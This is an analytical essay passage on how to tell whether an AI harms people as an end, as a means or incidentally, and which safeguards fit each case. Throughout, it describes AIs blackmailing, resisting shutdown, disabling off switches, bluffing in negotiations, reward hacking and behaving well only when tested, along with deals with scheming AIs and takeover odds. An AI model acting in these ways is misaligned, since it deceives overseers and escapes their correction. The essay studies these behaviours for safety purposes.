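Ward and colleagues ask whether the agent would still have had a reason to act if the outcome had been certain to happen anyway, not whether the outcome was necessary. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. She would have no reason to water them if they would grow just as well without her, so by this test she intends their growth.

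In its simplest form, the definition compares what the agent did, a, with something else it could have done, a′. The agent intended to cause an outcome o by doing a if a′ would have been worse than a as things stood, but

U(a′, with o certain) ≥ U(a)

where U is how good the agent expects things to be by its own standards.

The removal test takes away the harm and leaves the plan alone. This one, which can be called the guarantee test, keeps the harm and lets the agent choose a different plan. We can run it on three AIs from the earlier examples, each of which would kill 10,000 people:

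1. The hostile AI, with w = −0.001, gives up nine power plants to poison the river. The deaths are worth ten plants to it, so it comes out one plant ahead. If a plague were certain to kill the same people, it could leave the river alone and be ten plants ahead.
2. The AI that fears a shutdown has w = 0.001, so it counts the deaths as a loss of ten plants. If it does nothing, the residents shut it down and it loses a hundred. If the plague were certain to kill them, it could do nothing and lose only ten.
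3. The AI with coolant to get rid of has w = 0. Draining it into the river loses the AI nothing, while a pipe to somewhere safe would mean giving up one plant. The plague wouldn't make the pipe any cheaper.

| The AI | Value of what it does, in plants | Value of the alternative | Value of the alternative if the people will die anyway | Are the deaths intended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | +1 | 0 | +10 | Yes |
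| Fears a shutdown | −10 | −100 | −10 | Yes |
| Has coolant to dump | 0 | −1 | −1 | No |

Like the law, the guarantee test groups harm as an end with harm as a means. A second guarantee, that nobody could ever shut the AIs down, can separate them. The second AI would then leave the river alone and lose nothing, while the hostile AI would still poison it to come out one plant ahead. This is a small version of the satisfied-goals test.

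Ward and colleagues add two refinements. The first covers agents who act for several reasons, none of them sufficient alone. Alice might give to charity to help people, impress her friends and pay less tax, but keep her money if she could get only one of these. The full definition therefore uses the smallest set of outcomes that would together remove the reason to act. This leaves out the charity's newsletter, which she receives but doesn't care about. The second refinement excludes outcomes that happen by luck. A spy who sends a submarine a false signal doesn't intentionally steer it into a minefield if the signal never arrives and the captain happens to go that way.

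The definition uses a causal diagram, in which arrows run from the agent's decision to its effects and on to whatever the agent values. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome lies on a path from the decision to something the agent values. This quickly rules out some intentions, but the problem of closeness remains. If we draw an arrow from the residents' deaths to the AI's survival, the AI that fears a shutdown intended them to die. But we could also draw the poison as making people too ill to reach the switch, with their deaths on a separate branch. Making the deaths certain would then do nothing to protect the AI, so by the definition it didn't intend them. Researchers would need evidence about how the AI itself represents the plan, because otherwise the verdict would depend on how they chose to draw the diagram.

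### Trying the test on real systems

Nobody can read a language model's full picture of the world, so Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural version of the test, in which researchers guarantee an outcome in advance and see whether the AI changes what it does. Ward and colleagues prove that this version gives the same answer as the original definition if the AI always responds to changes in the way that best serves its goals and abandons a plan only for a better one. Real systems meet these conditions only roughly.

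They first applied it to agents that other researchers had trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs toward a coin. One agent had always found the coin at the far end of the level. When the researchers placed the coin right in front of it, it kept running to the end, so it hadn't been running to get the coin. An agent that had trained with coins in many places changed its route, which is evidence that it intended to get the coin.

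Ward and colleagues tested GPT-4's intentions by editing its prompt. In the original prompt, a user who thought they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and the model told them to call the emergency services. When the prompt also said that an ambulance was already on the way, the model advised the user to take the aspirin. Ward and colleagues conclude from this change that the model had intended to get the user medical help.

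In another conversation, GPT-4 had instructions to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit until the user mentioned a banana, and kept hinting if the user mentioned an apple instead. When it was told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey" and then moved on to "banana", as one would expect if saying "monkey" were a means.

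The test went wrong in a third example, in which GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, a powerful explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, the result implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped once they already knew how. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may instead have made the model notice what it was translating or give more weight to avoiding harm.

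These examples show that the test is usable, but a handful of conversations with an old model can't establish how often the test identifies intentions correctly. The C-4 case points to the main practical difficulty. A sentence that fixes an outcome also gives the model other information, any of which could change its behaviour. The apple was a useful control because it changed the conversation without providing the outcome the model intended. A test of the AI at the river would need a similar control, such as news of a plague in a different town.

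In one condition of Anthropic's blackmail experiment, the models had nothing to gain, which made it a rough version of a guarantee. The result of that condition is much better evidence of why the models blackmailed Kyle in the other conditions than anything they said about it.

### What the AI believes, says and suspects

Intention depends on what the agent believes. Ward and colleagues use a well-known philosophical example in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and killed him, but he didn't intend to kill him that way.

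English law requires jurors to decide what the defendant actually foresaw. In 1960 the House of Lords held that a defendant must be presumed to have foreseen whatever a reasonable person would have foreseen, but Parliament reversed this in 1967.

Intent is harder to judge when an AI has talked itself into a convenient belief, as Mythos 5 seems to have done about the programmer it attacked. The criminal law doctrine of wilful blindness partly addresses this. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) explains that courts can treat someone who deliberately avoids finding something out as though they knew it. The doctrine would cover an AI that suspected the town drank from the river and chose not to check. It works less well on an AI that did check but reasoned badly, because under the Model Penal Code a person who actually believes that a fact is false doesn't know it. A test for AIs could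 instead look at whether the mistakes are all biased in the same direction, as those of Mythos 5 were.

An AI's stated reasons, like a defendant's, may not be its real ones. The trial judge in *Moloney* told the jurors that they couldn't take the top off a man's head and look inside, so they had to go by what he did, what he said and the circumstances. Unlike a jury, researchers can examine a model's internal activity. They can also put the model back in the same situation many times with one detail changed, as the UK AISI did with Mythos 5.

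Those advantages shrink if the model suspects it is being tested. The guarantee test compares what an AI does in two situations, so it works only if the AI does something harmful in at least one of them. A hostile AI that behaves well whenever it might be observed gives researchers nothing to compare. The guarantee could also arouse suspicion, since a plague that strikes exactly the people an AI was about to poison would look made up. Harmless behaviour in the test is therefore much weaker evidence from a model that often recognises tests than from one that rarely does.

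### Can an AI have a guilty mind?

Legal scholars disagree about whether it makes sense to speak of an AI's intentions. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin describe AI programs as risky agents that have no intentions. One way the law deals with such agents, they write, is to hold them to a standard of reasonable behaviour. At the other extreme, the European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated robots might eventually become "electronic persons" with their own legal status.

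Gervais and Nay reject both approaches. They regard legal intent as a tool for allocating responsibility rather than a description of what goes on in a mind. Courts already convict companies of crimes, although a company has no mind apart from those of the people in it.

Two experiments tested whether AI agents behave in ways that courts usually treat as signs of intent. In one, an agent had to set up a web server while files went missing and settings broke. In 50 trials, it often changed its methods and sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. In the other, pairs of agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. Without any instruction to bluff, they claimed budget limits and costs that didn't exist.

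This is reasonable evidence that the agents were pursuing goals, though an AI coding tool designed and ran the experiments with little human steering, so it would be useful for others to repeat them. It doesn't help much to tell the kinds of harm apart. The hostile AI and the one that fears a shutdown would both try again if their first attempt to poison the river failed, and the one with coolant to dump would try again if its first drain got blocked.

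Gervais and Nay decline to attribute mens rea to the AI itself, because punishment makes sense only for something that people can meaningfully blame. They would instead look for it in the people who released the AI. A company may be reckless if it knows that its agents pursue goals persistently and sometimes deceive people, but still puts them in charge of something dangerous without safeguards, even if nobody there foresaw the particular harm.

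That seems a sensible way to assign blame, but it doesn't change how the harm is classified. The guarantee test concerns what an AI would do if its situation changed, which researchers can study without deciding whether it is conscious or deserves punishment. An AI might also poison a town because it wants the residents dead, while the company that built it was merely careless. A court could convict the company's directors without proof of the AI's motive, but engineers trying to protect the next town would need to know it.

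## Which safeguards work against which kind of harm?

An AI harms people when the benefit to its other goals outweighs how much it cares about avoiding the harm. Most safeguards either reduce that benefit or make the AI care more about avoiding harm. Removing the benefit entirely stops an AI that harms people only as a means, but a hostile AI, which values the harm itself, will hurt people even at some loss to its other goals. The main defence against harm as an end is therefore to keep the AI from ever wanting it.

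### Taking the reward out of spite

If developers select AIs for beating rival AIs, an AI can gain as much from a rival's loss as from its own success. Macé and colleagues suggest selecting AIs by their absolute scores instead.

This isn't always practical, and tournament organizers usually reward the highest-ranked entries. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld imagines a tournament in which players can sometimes secretly make an opponent lose 100 points without losing any themselves. A player who cares only about their own points has no reason to do this, but a player who wants to come first does.

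He proposes splitting the entrants into two groups. Players face only the other group and are ranked only within their own, so hurting an opponent can't improve a player's rank. The results are less accurate because each player faces fewer opponents, for example 20 instead of 39 in a tournament with 40 entrants.

Neither method removes the advantage that spite can bring in bargaining. The spiteful AI that scared its rival away from a building site ended up with more power plants, so it would get a high absolute score too. Macé and colleagues therefore also suggest removing games like Chicken from training, because each side does best in them by convincing the other that it won't back down. They propose rewarding agents for benefiting others, and searching for situations that provoke spite so that it can be penalised there.

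An AI without spite might get worse deals from rivals who know that it won't fight at a loss. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, partly because rivals often won't know the AI's preferences. They think reducing spite is moderately more likely to do good than harm.

### Choosing what an AI learns from

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) comes close to directly testing whether writing about AI makes AIs behave worse. It found that a model trained on text with discussion of AI removed misbehaved less than one trained on ordinary web text. Adding invented texts about AIs behaving well reduced misbehavior far more than the filtering did, even though these texts made up only about 1% of the training data. The results support Anthropic's view that stories about AI contributed to blackmail, although the filter removed discussion of AI in general, not just stories about villainous AIs.

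Filtering can still help if developers know what to remove. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a system that predicts what kind of misalignment a set of training data will cause and uses the predictions to clean the data. The researchers tried it on 1,000 conversations that had already passed content moderation. It added the least misalignment in all four models they trained, tying with a simpler filter in one. Removing half the data at random was the worst option for three of the four.

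Removing harmful actions from training data may not reduce misalignment at all. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), researchers trained models on records of AI agents at work. The models were just as misaligned when the harmful actions had been deleted from the records, apparently because traces of the original agent's character remained in the rest of the data. Replacing the model that produces the data seems to work better, as it did for the version of Gemini that had learned blackmail from its teacher model.

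None of these results is specifically about hostility. Developers could test whether training has produced hostility by measuring what a model will give up to hurt someone. *neuralFOMO* (2025) reports that in a game about dividing points, the model Qwen-3-30B gave up four of its own points to lower its opponent's score. This is the right kind of evidence, but it is weak because a model playing a game may assume that it is supposed to win.

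### Values that a single error can't reverse

An AI that has learned exactly what people value would be disastrous if an error reversed its goals. *Hyperexistential separation*, the Alignment Forum's version of the Arbital page on fates worse than death, considers giving the AI an extra goal as a decoy, under which the worst possible thing is a sheet of paper with a certain meaningless code on it. If an error reversed its goals, the AI would fill the universe with these sheets, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. Anyone who wanted to threaten the AI would also threaten to print the code.

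But the decoy wouldn't last. The AI could work out that nobody would bother to print the code if it had no goal about the code. The easiest way to prevent the printing would be to build any successor without the decoy, and the successor's human values would then be unprotected.

A simpler safeguard is to have the people who rate outcomes give death and everything worse the same score, such as 0, and good outcomes a higher score, such as 1. An AI with reversed goals would aim for 0, but it would have no reason to prefer torturing people to killing them quickly. The drawback is that an AI with the correct goals would have no reason to prefer the quick death either.

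Labels can't remove a language model's knowledge of what people dread. At most, they can prevent the reward from training the model to care whether people dread an outcome.

### Making peace pay better than attack

Developers don't have to change an AI's goals to protect against instrumental harm if they can give the AI a better way to achieve them. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that the law could do this by letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. They start with a game between a misaligned AI and humanity. Shutting the AI down or retraining it counts as a human attack. The first number in each cell is the AI's payoff and the second is humanity's.

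| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Whatever the other side does, attacking pays better. So both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each.

Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down and has nothing more to lose. A right not to be deleted might help, but only by a narrow margin. People would still make the AI work for them, and it would obey only if this left it with more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting. People would do better to leave the AI alone unless they could keep more than 3,000 for themselves. Salib and Goldstein show that if a surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there wouldn't be enough to satisfy both sides.

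Trade works better because it creates something new to share. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing power. Courts can enforce small trades, but a contract in which each side promised never to destroy the other would be worthless, since no court would be left to enforce it after a breach. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 trades both have more than the 5,000 they could have gained from a surprise attack. An AI with property also has something to lose, so fines could start to deter it.

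Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, and say that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. That is too optimistic, because an impatient AI may never value its future trades highly enough to prefer them to attacking. If it discounts the future by 5% a year and trades once a week, all its trades together are worth only about 3,040 to it, however long they continue, so it would rather attack. With daily trades the total is about 21,000, so the trades have to be frequent or large.

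The AI must also need something from people. Salib and Goldstein argue that human work could stay valuable long after AIs are better at everything, because an AI that spends time on minor tasks has less time for important ones. They accept that the argument fails if the energy that keeps people alive is worth more to the AI than their work, or if the AI is so powerful that it could take everything with almost no loss to itself.

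### Trading with an AI that hates people

In Salib and Goldstein's game, neither side cares how well the other does. Suppose instead that the AI gives humanity's payoff a weight of w = −0.5. Each trade gives both sides 3, but humanity's gain counts against the AI's, leaving the AI with 1.5. It would need 3,334 trades to prefer peace, twice as many as before. At w = −1, a trade is worth nothing to the AI, so no number of trades would make it prefer peace.

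So people could still buy peace from a mildly hostile AI, but not from a strongly hostile one. People might also have good reason to refuse such a deal. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* gives the example of an AI that wants to be a sadistic dictator over other digital minds, including copies of people. Paying this AI would help it become one, unless it could commit to spending the money on something else.

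### Promises that an AI can believe

People could also make deals with AIs without changing the law. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes bargains with misaligned AIs that are too weak to have a good chance of taking over but could help people stop stronger ones. A company might promise a model it no longer uses some future resources in return for pointing out where its copies secretly sabotaged safety research. People can check that kind of evidence straight away, so it is worth more to them than a promise never to attempt a takeover, which they can't check.

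The AI has the same difficulty with human promises. As Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out, people control much of what an AI sees, so it may not be able to tell a real offer from a trick.

The less an AI trusts people to keep a deal, the more they have to offer it. Suppose an AI thinks it has a 1% chance of taking over, and that success would let it build a billion power plants. Trying is worth 10 million plants to it on average, so a guaranteed offer of slightly more than that should be enough to dissuade it. If it sees only a 20% chance that people will keep their word, they have to offer more than 50 million.

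Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* builds on Lukas Finnveden's proposal that AI companies publish rules about when they will be honest with their models. Such rules are hard to make credible because companies routinely lie to models to test them. For example, Anthropic had to invent an executive named Kyle who was having an affair to find out whether its models would blackmail anyone. Every such test gives later models another reason to distrust a company's offers. A company could separate its offers from its tests by reserving a particular channel for true statements, but the model would still have to believe that the channel was genuine.

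Even a company whose promises are credible may have little to offer an AI. The company can't commit humanity to giving it a share of the distant future. If AI progress is very fast, there may also be very little time between the stage when developers can control AIs without offering them anything and the stage when AIs want more than anyone can offer.

### Giving an AI what it cheaply wants

The satisfied-goals test is a thought experiment, but developers could give an AI with certain goals everything it wants. Suppose an AI wants high scores on its tasks, and gets 0.6 on average for honest work and 0.9 for cheating, so it gains 0.3 by cheating. If its developers give it a score of 1 for anything that isn't dangerous, it gains nothing by cheating.

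Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes a safeguard for flawed training that sometimes rewards cheating. Before this stage of training, developers would teach the AI to want a high score on whatever task it is doing. When a cheat then earned a reward, training would ideally strengthen this fairly harmless wish rather than a desire for power or a villainous character. The wish acts like a dam's spillway, which gives floodwater a safe way out. Once the AI was in use, developers would promise it full marks so that the wish would stop affecting what it did.

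Some developers already use inoculation prompting, in which they tell a model during training that cheating is acceptable, so that it doesn't learn to associate cheating with being bad. Redwood Research cites experiments in which models trained this way still cheated or became somewhat misaligned, and suggests adding a spillway as a second defence.

The proposal has several weaknesses. An AI might cheat out of habit, in which case giving it full marks wouldn't stop it. It might put in less effort once it had nothing left to gain. The wish for a high score might displace its better motives during training, leaving nothing good to guide it once the wish was satisfied. When Redwood Research published the idea, it was still running its first experiments on it.

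The attack by Mythos 5 on a stranger's software project shows why the AI's exact motive matters. A promise of full marks might have prevented the attack if the model wanted a good score, but it would have done little if the model had learned never to give up on a task.

Giving an AI something it wants that is easy to provide also doesn't remove its wishes that are harder to satisfy. An AI that wanted both high scores and control of the world would still want control after getting high scores, and might have more time to pursue it.

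### Protecting people the AI has no use for

Bargains offer little protection from incidental harm if the AI gains nothing from people either way. Even slight concern for people might be enough to protect them if the AI is patient and has no rivals. That concern may not be enough in a race, but a rule imposed from outside can help. In the earlier example of two equal rivals, an AI that paused alone for a month lost 1/35 of what it hoped to gain. If a rule made both pause, neither would fall behind, and each would lose only about as much as a patient AI with no rivals. An AI that valued people's survival at a millionth of what it hoped to gain would then spare them, though it would let them die if it had to pause alone.

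Limits on pollution and land use work even if the AI doesn't care about people. A 200-terawatt cap on heat from industry would allow ten times as much energy use as today, while limiting the resulting surface warming to about 0.3°C, including feedback from clouds and water vapour. Protecting farmland would keep solar panels from covering it. But these limits would be useless after a takeover, because nobody would be able to enforce them.

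Another approach is to penalise side effects during training. Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed one version in 2019, called attainable utility preservation. In simplified form, the AI's reward for an action a is

R′(a) = R(a) − (λ/N) Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)|

R is the ordinary reward. The developers also choose N other goals, which can be quite arbitrary. Qᵢ(a) is how well the AI could achieve the i-th goal after doing a, and Qᵢ(nothing) is how well the AI could achieve it after doing nothing. λ sets how heavily differences between the two count.

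Suppose the three extra goals are supplying clean water, catching fish and building roads. Draining coolant into the river lowers the AI's ability to supply water by 9 points and to catch fish by 6, and doesn't affect its ability to build roads. The average change is 5. At λ = 0.5 the penalty is 2.5 power plants, so the AI would rather give up one plant to build the pipe. At λ = 0.1 the penalty is half a plant, so the AI drains the coolant and poisons the river.

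The formula contains nothing about human welfare, so it could restrain even an AI with w = 0. It also counts increases in ability, so an AI that disabled its off switch would incur a penalty for becoming better able to achieve almost any goal. However, an AI that saved a town from a flood would also incur a penalty.

Researchers tested the method mainly in small grid worlds and simple games, where it is clear what doing nothing means and fairly easy to calculate what the AI could achieve. Neither is true of a language model carrying out tasks on the internet. The formula is now more useful as a precise statement of the problem than as a training method. A more practical version for current models is to make them describe a plan's side effects and get permission before doing anything that would be hard to undo.

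### Letting people refuse

An AI might drug a town's water because it wants the residents to feel content. It would do much less damage if it had to ask them first and accept their answer, because its idea of their welfare is mistaken and more concern for them wouldn't correct it.

Some mistakes are hard to recognise in advance, so people also need to be able to correct the AI afterwards. The AI could begin with a few volunteers and with changes that it can reverse, but these precautions protect only people who already exist. If an AI tries to create happy minds and gets them slightly wrong, those minds can't refuse to be created, so somebody else would have to approve each new kind.

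An AI with distorted concern may see a refusal as an obstacle. If it values a contented town as much as ten power plants, it would give up nine of them to change the residents' minds, hide the drug or disable its off switch. Its concern then leads to instrumental harm. People's power to refuse is safest if the AI cares about their refusals in themselves, or if it can't get around them.

### Where the safeguards conflict

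Teaching an AI to care about people makes incidental harm less likely but can make distorted concern more dangerous. In the river examples, the AI gives up one power plant to build the pipe that keeps coolant out of the water, and one to make the drug. Each affects 10,000 people. If the AI values a resident's contentment as highly as a resident's life, it will both build the pipe and make the drug whenever w is above 0.0001, so no choice of w gives the town clean water without the drug.

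The solution is to teach AI to strongly avoid doing things to people without their consent. Such an AI would build the pipe but would not give people the drug without their consent. It would do less good than an AI that understood welfare perfectly, but much less harm than one that misunderstood it slightly.

Keeping human values out of an AI prevents it from tormenting people on purpose, but also from looking after them, because it doesn't know what they value. *Hyperexistential separation* suggests that such an AI should instead avoid all effects on the world except those its operators have approved. This works only if developers can reliably limit side effects.

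Deterrence has a similar problem. People may want their AIs to punish attackers, but Macé and colleagues warn that agents trained to punish may come to value punishment for its own sake. Developers could counter this by making some agents cheat occasionally during training. Suppose cheating gains an agent five points and cheaters always get caught. A fine of six points deters cheating as well as endless punishment does, and the two policies score the same while nobody cheats. Once somebody does cheat, both sides lose all their future trades under endless punishment, so training would favour the fine. Developers could then check whether the AI still gave up points to punish someone when nobody would ever find out, which vengefulness would explain but deterrence wouldn't.

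Legal rights also make AIs harder to correct. If AIs can sue a company for deleting them, the company will find it harder to shut down an AI that has started putting drugs in the water. An AI that can own property might also buy the waterworks. The rights Salib and Goldstein propose therefore work better against an AI that wants computing power than against one that wants to improve people.

### What helps whatever the motive

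Limiting an AI's access to money, machines and dangerous materials helps against every kind of harm, as does keeping the ability to switch it off. An AI that can't reach a town's river can't poison it, whether it hates the town, fears it, ignores it or wants to make it happy. Protecting the possible victims also helps in every case. For example, a town that tests its own water is safer from both deliberate poisoning and pollution from coolant.

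| Safeguard | Terminal harm | Instrumental harm | Incidental harm | Distorted concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not rewarding AIs for rivals' losses | Helps prevent it | Helps a little | No effect | No effect |
| Better training data | Helps prevent it | Helps | May help | Uncertain |
| Keeping human values out | Prevents the worst forms | No effect | May make it worse | Helps prevent it |
| Bargains and legal rights | Fail if hostility is strong | Help while the AI needs people | Little effect | May block correction |
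| Satisfying cheap wishes, including a spillway | Doesn't stop an AI that is already hostile | Helps if the wish is the motive | Helps if the wish is the motive | Little effect |
| Teaching care for people | Helps prevent it | Helps if the care is strong | Helps | May make it worse |
| Penalising side effects | May help | May help | Helps if it can be made to work | May help |
| Limits on pollution and land use | Little effect | Little effect | Help while enforceable | Little effect |
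| Letting people refuse and correct | Helps if the AI can't get around it | Helps if the AI can't get around it | Helps if people see the harm coming | Helps most |
| Limiting the AI's power | Helps | Helps if it goes far enough | Helps | Helps |

Limiting an AI's power can make mass killing more likely, because an AI that is less sure of winning may have more reason to kill. In the earlier example, the AI that was almost certain to win spared people, while the weaker one killed a billion. To be safe, the limits would have to leave the AI with almost no chance of winning even if it used violence.

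Bargains and rights, by contrast, give AIs more resources. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI strong enough to threaten people but not to ignore them would almost certainly attack if it had no rights, so rights can't make conflict more likely. They accept that rights could make a conflict more destructive, and would withdraw them from AIs that used their wealth to become more dangerous. But their argument depends on a game in which each side always does better by attacking. If developers can keep an AI too weak to gain from an attack, giving it wealth could create the danger that rights are meant to remove.
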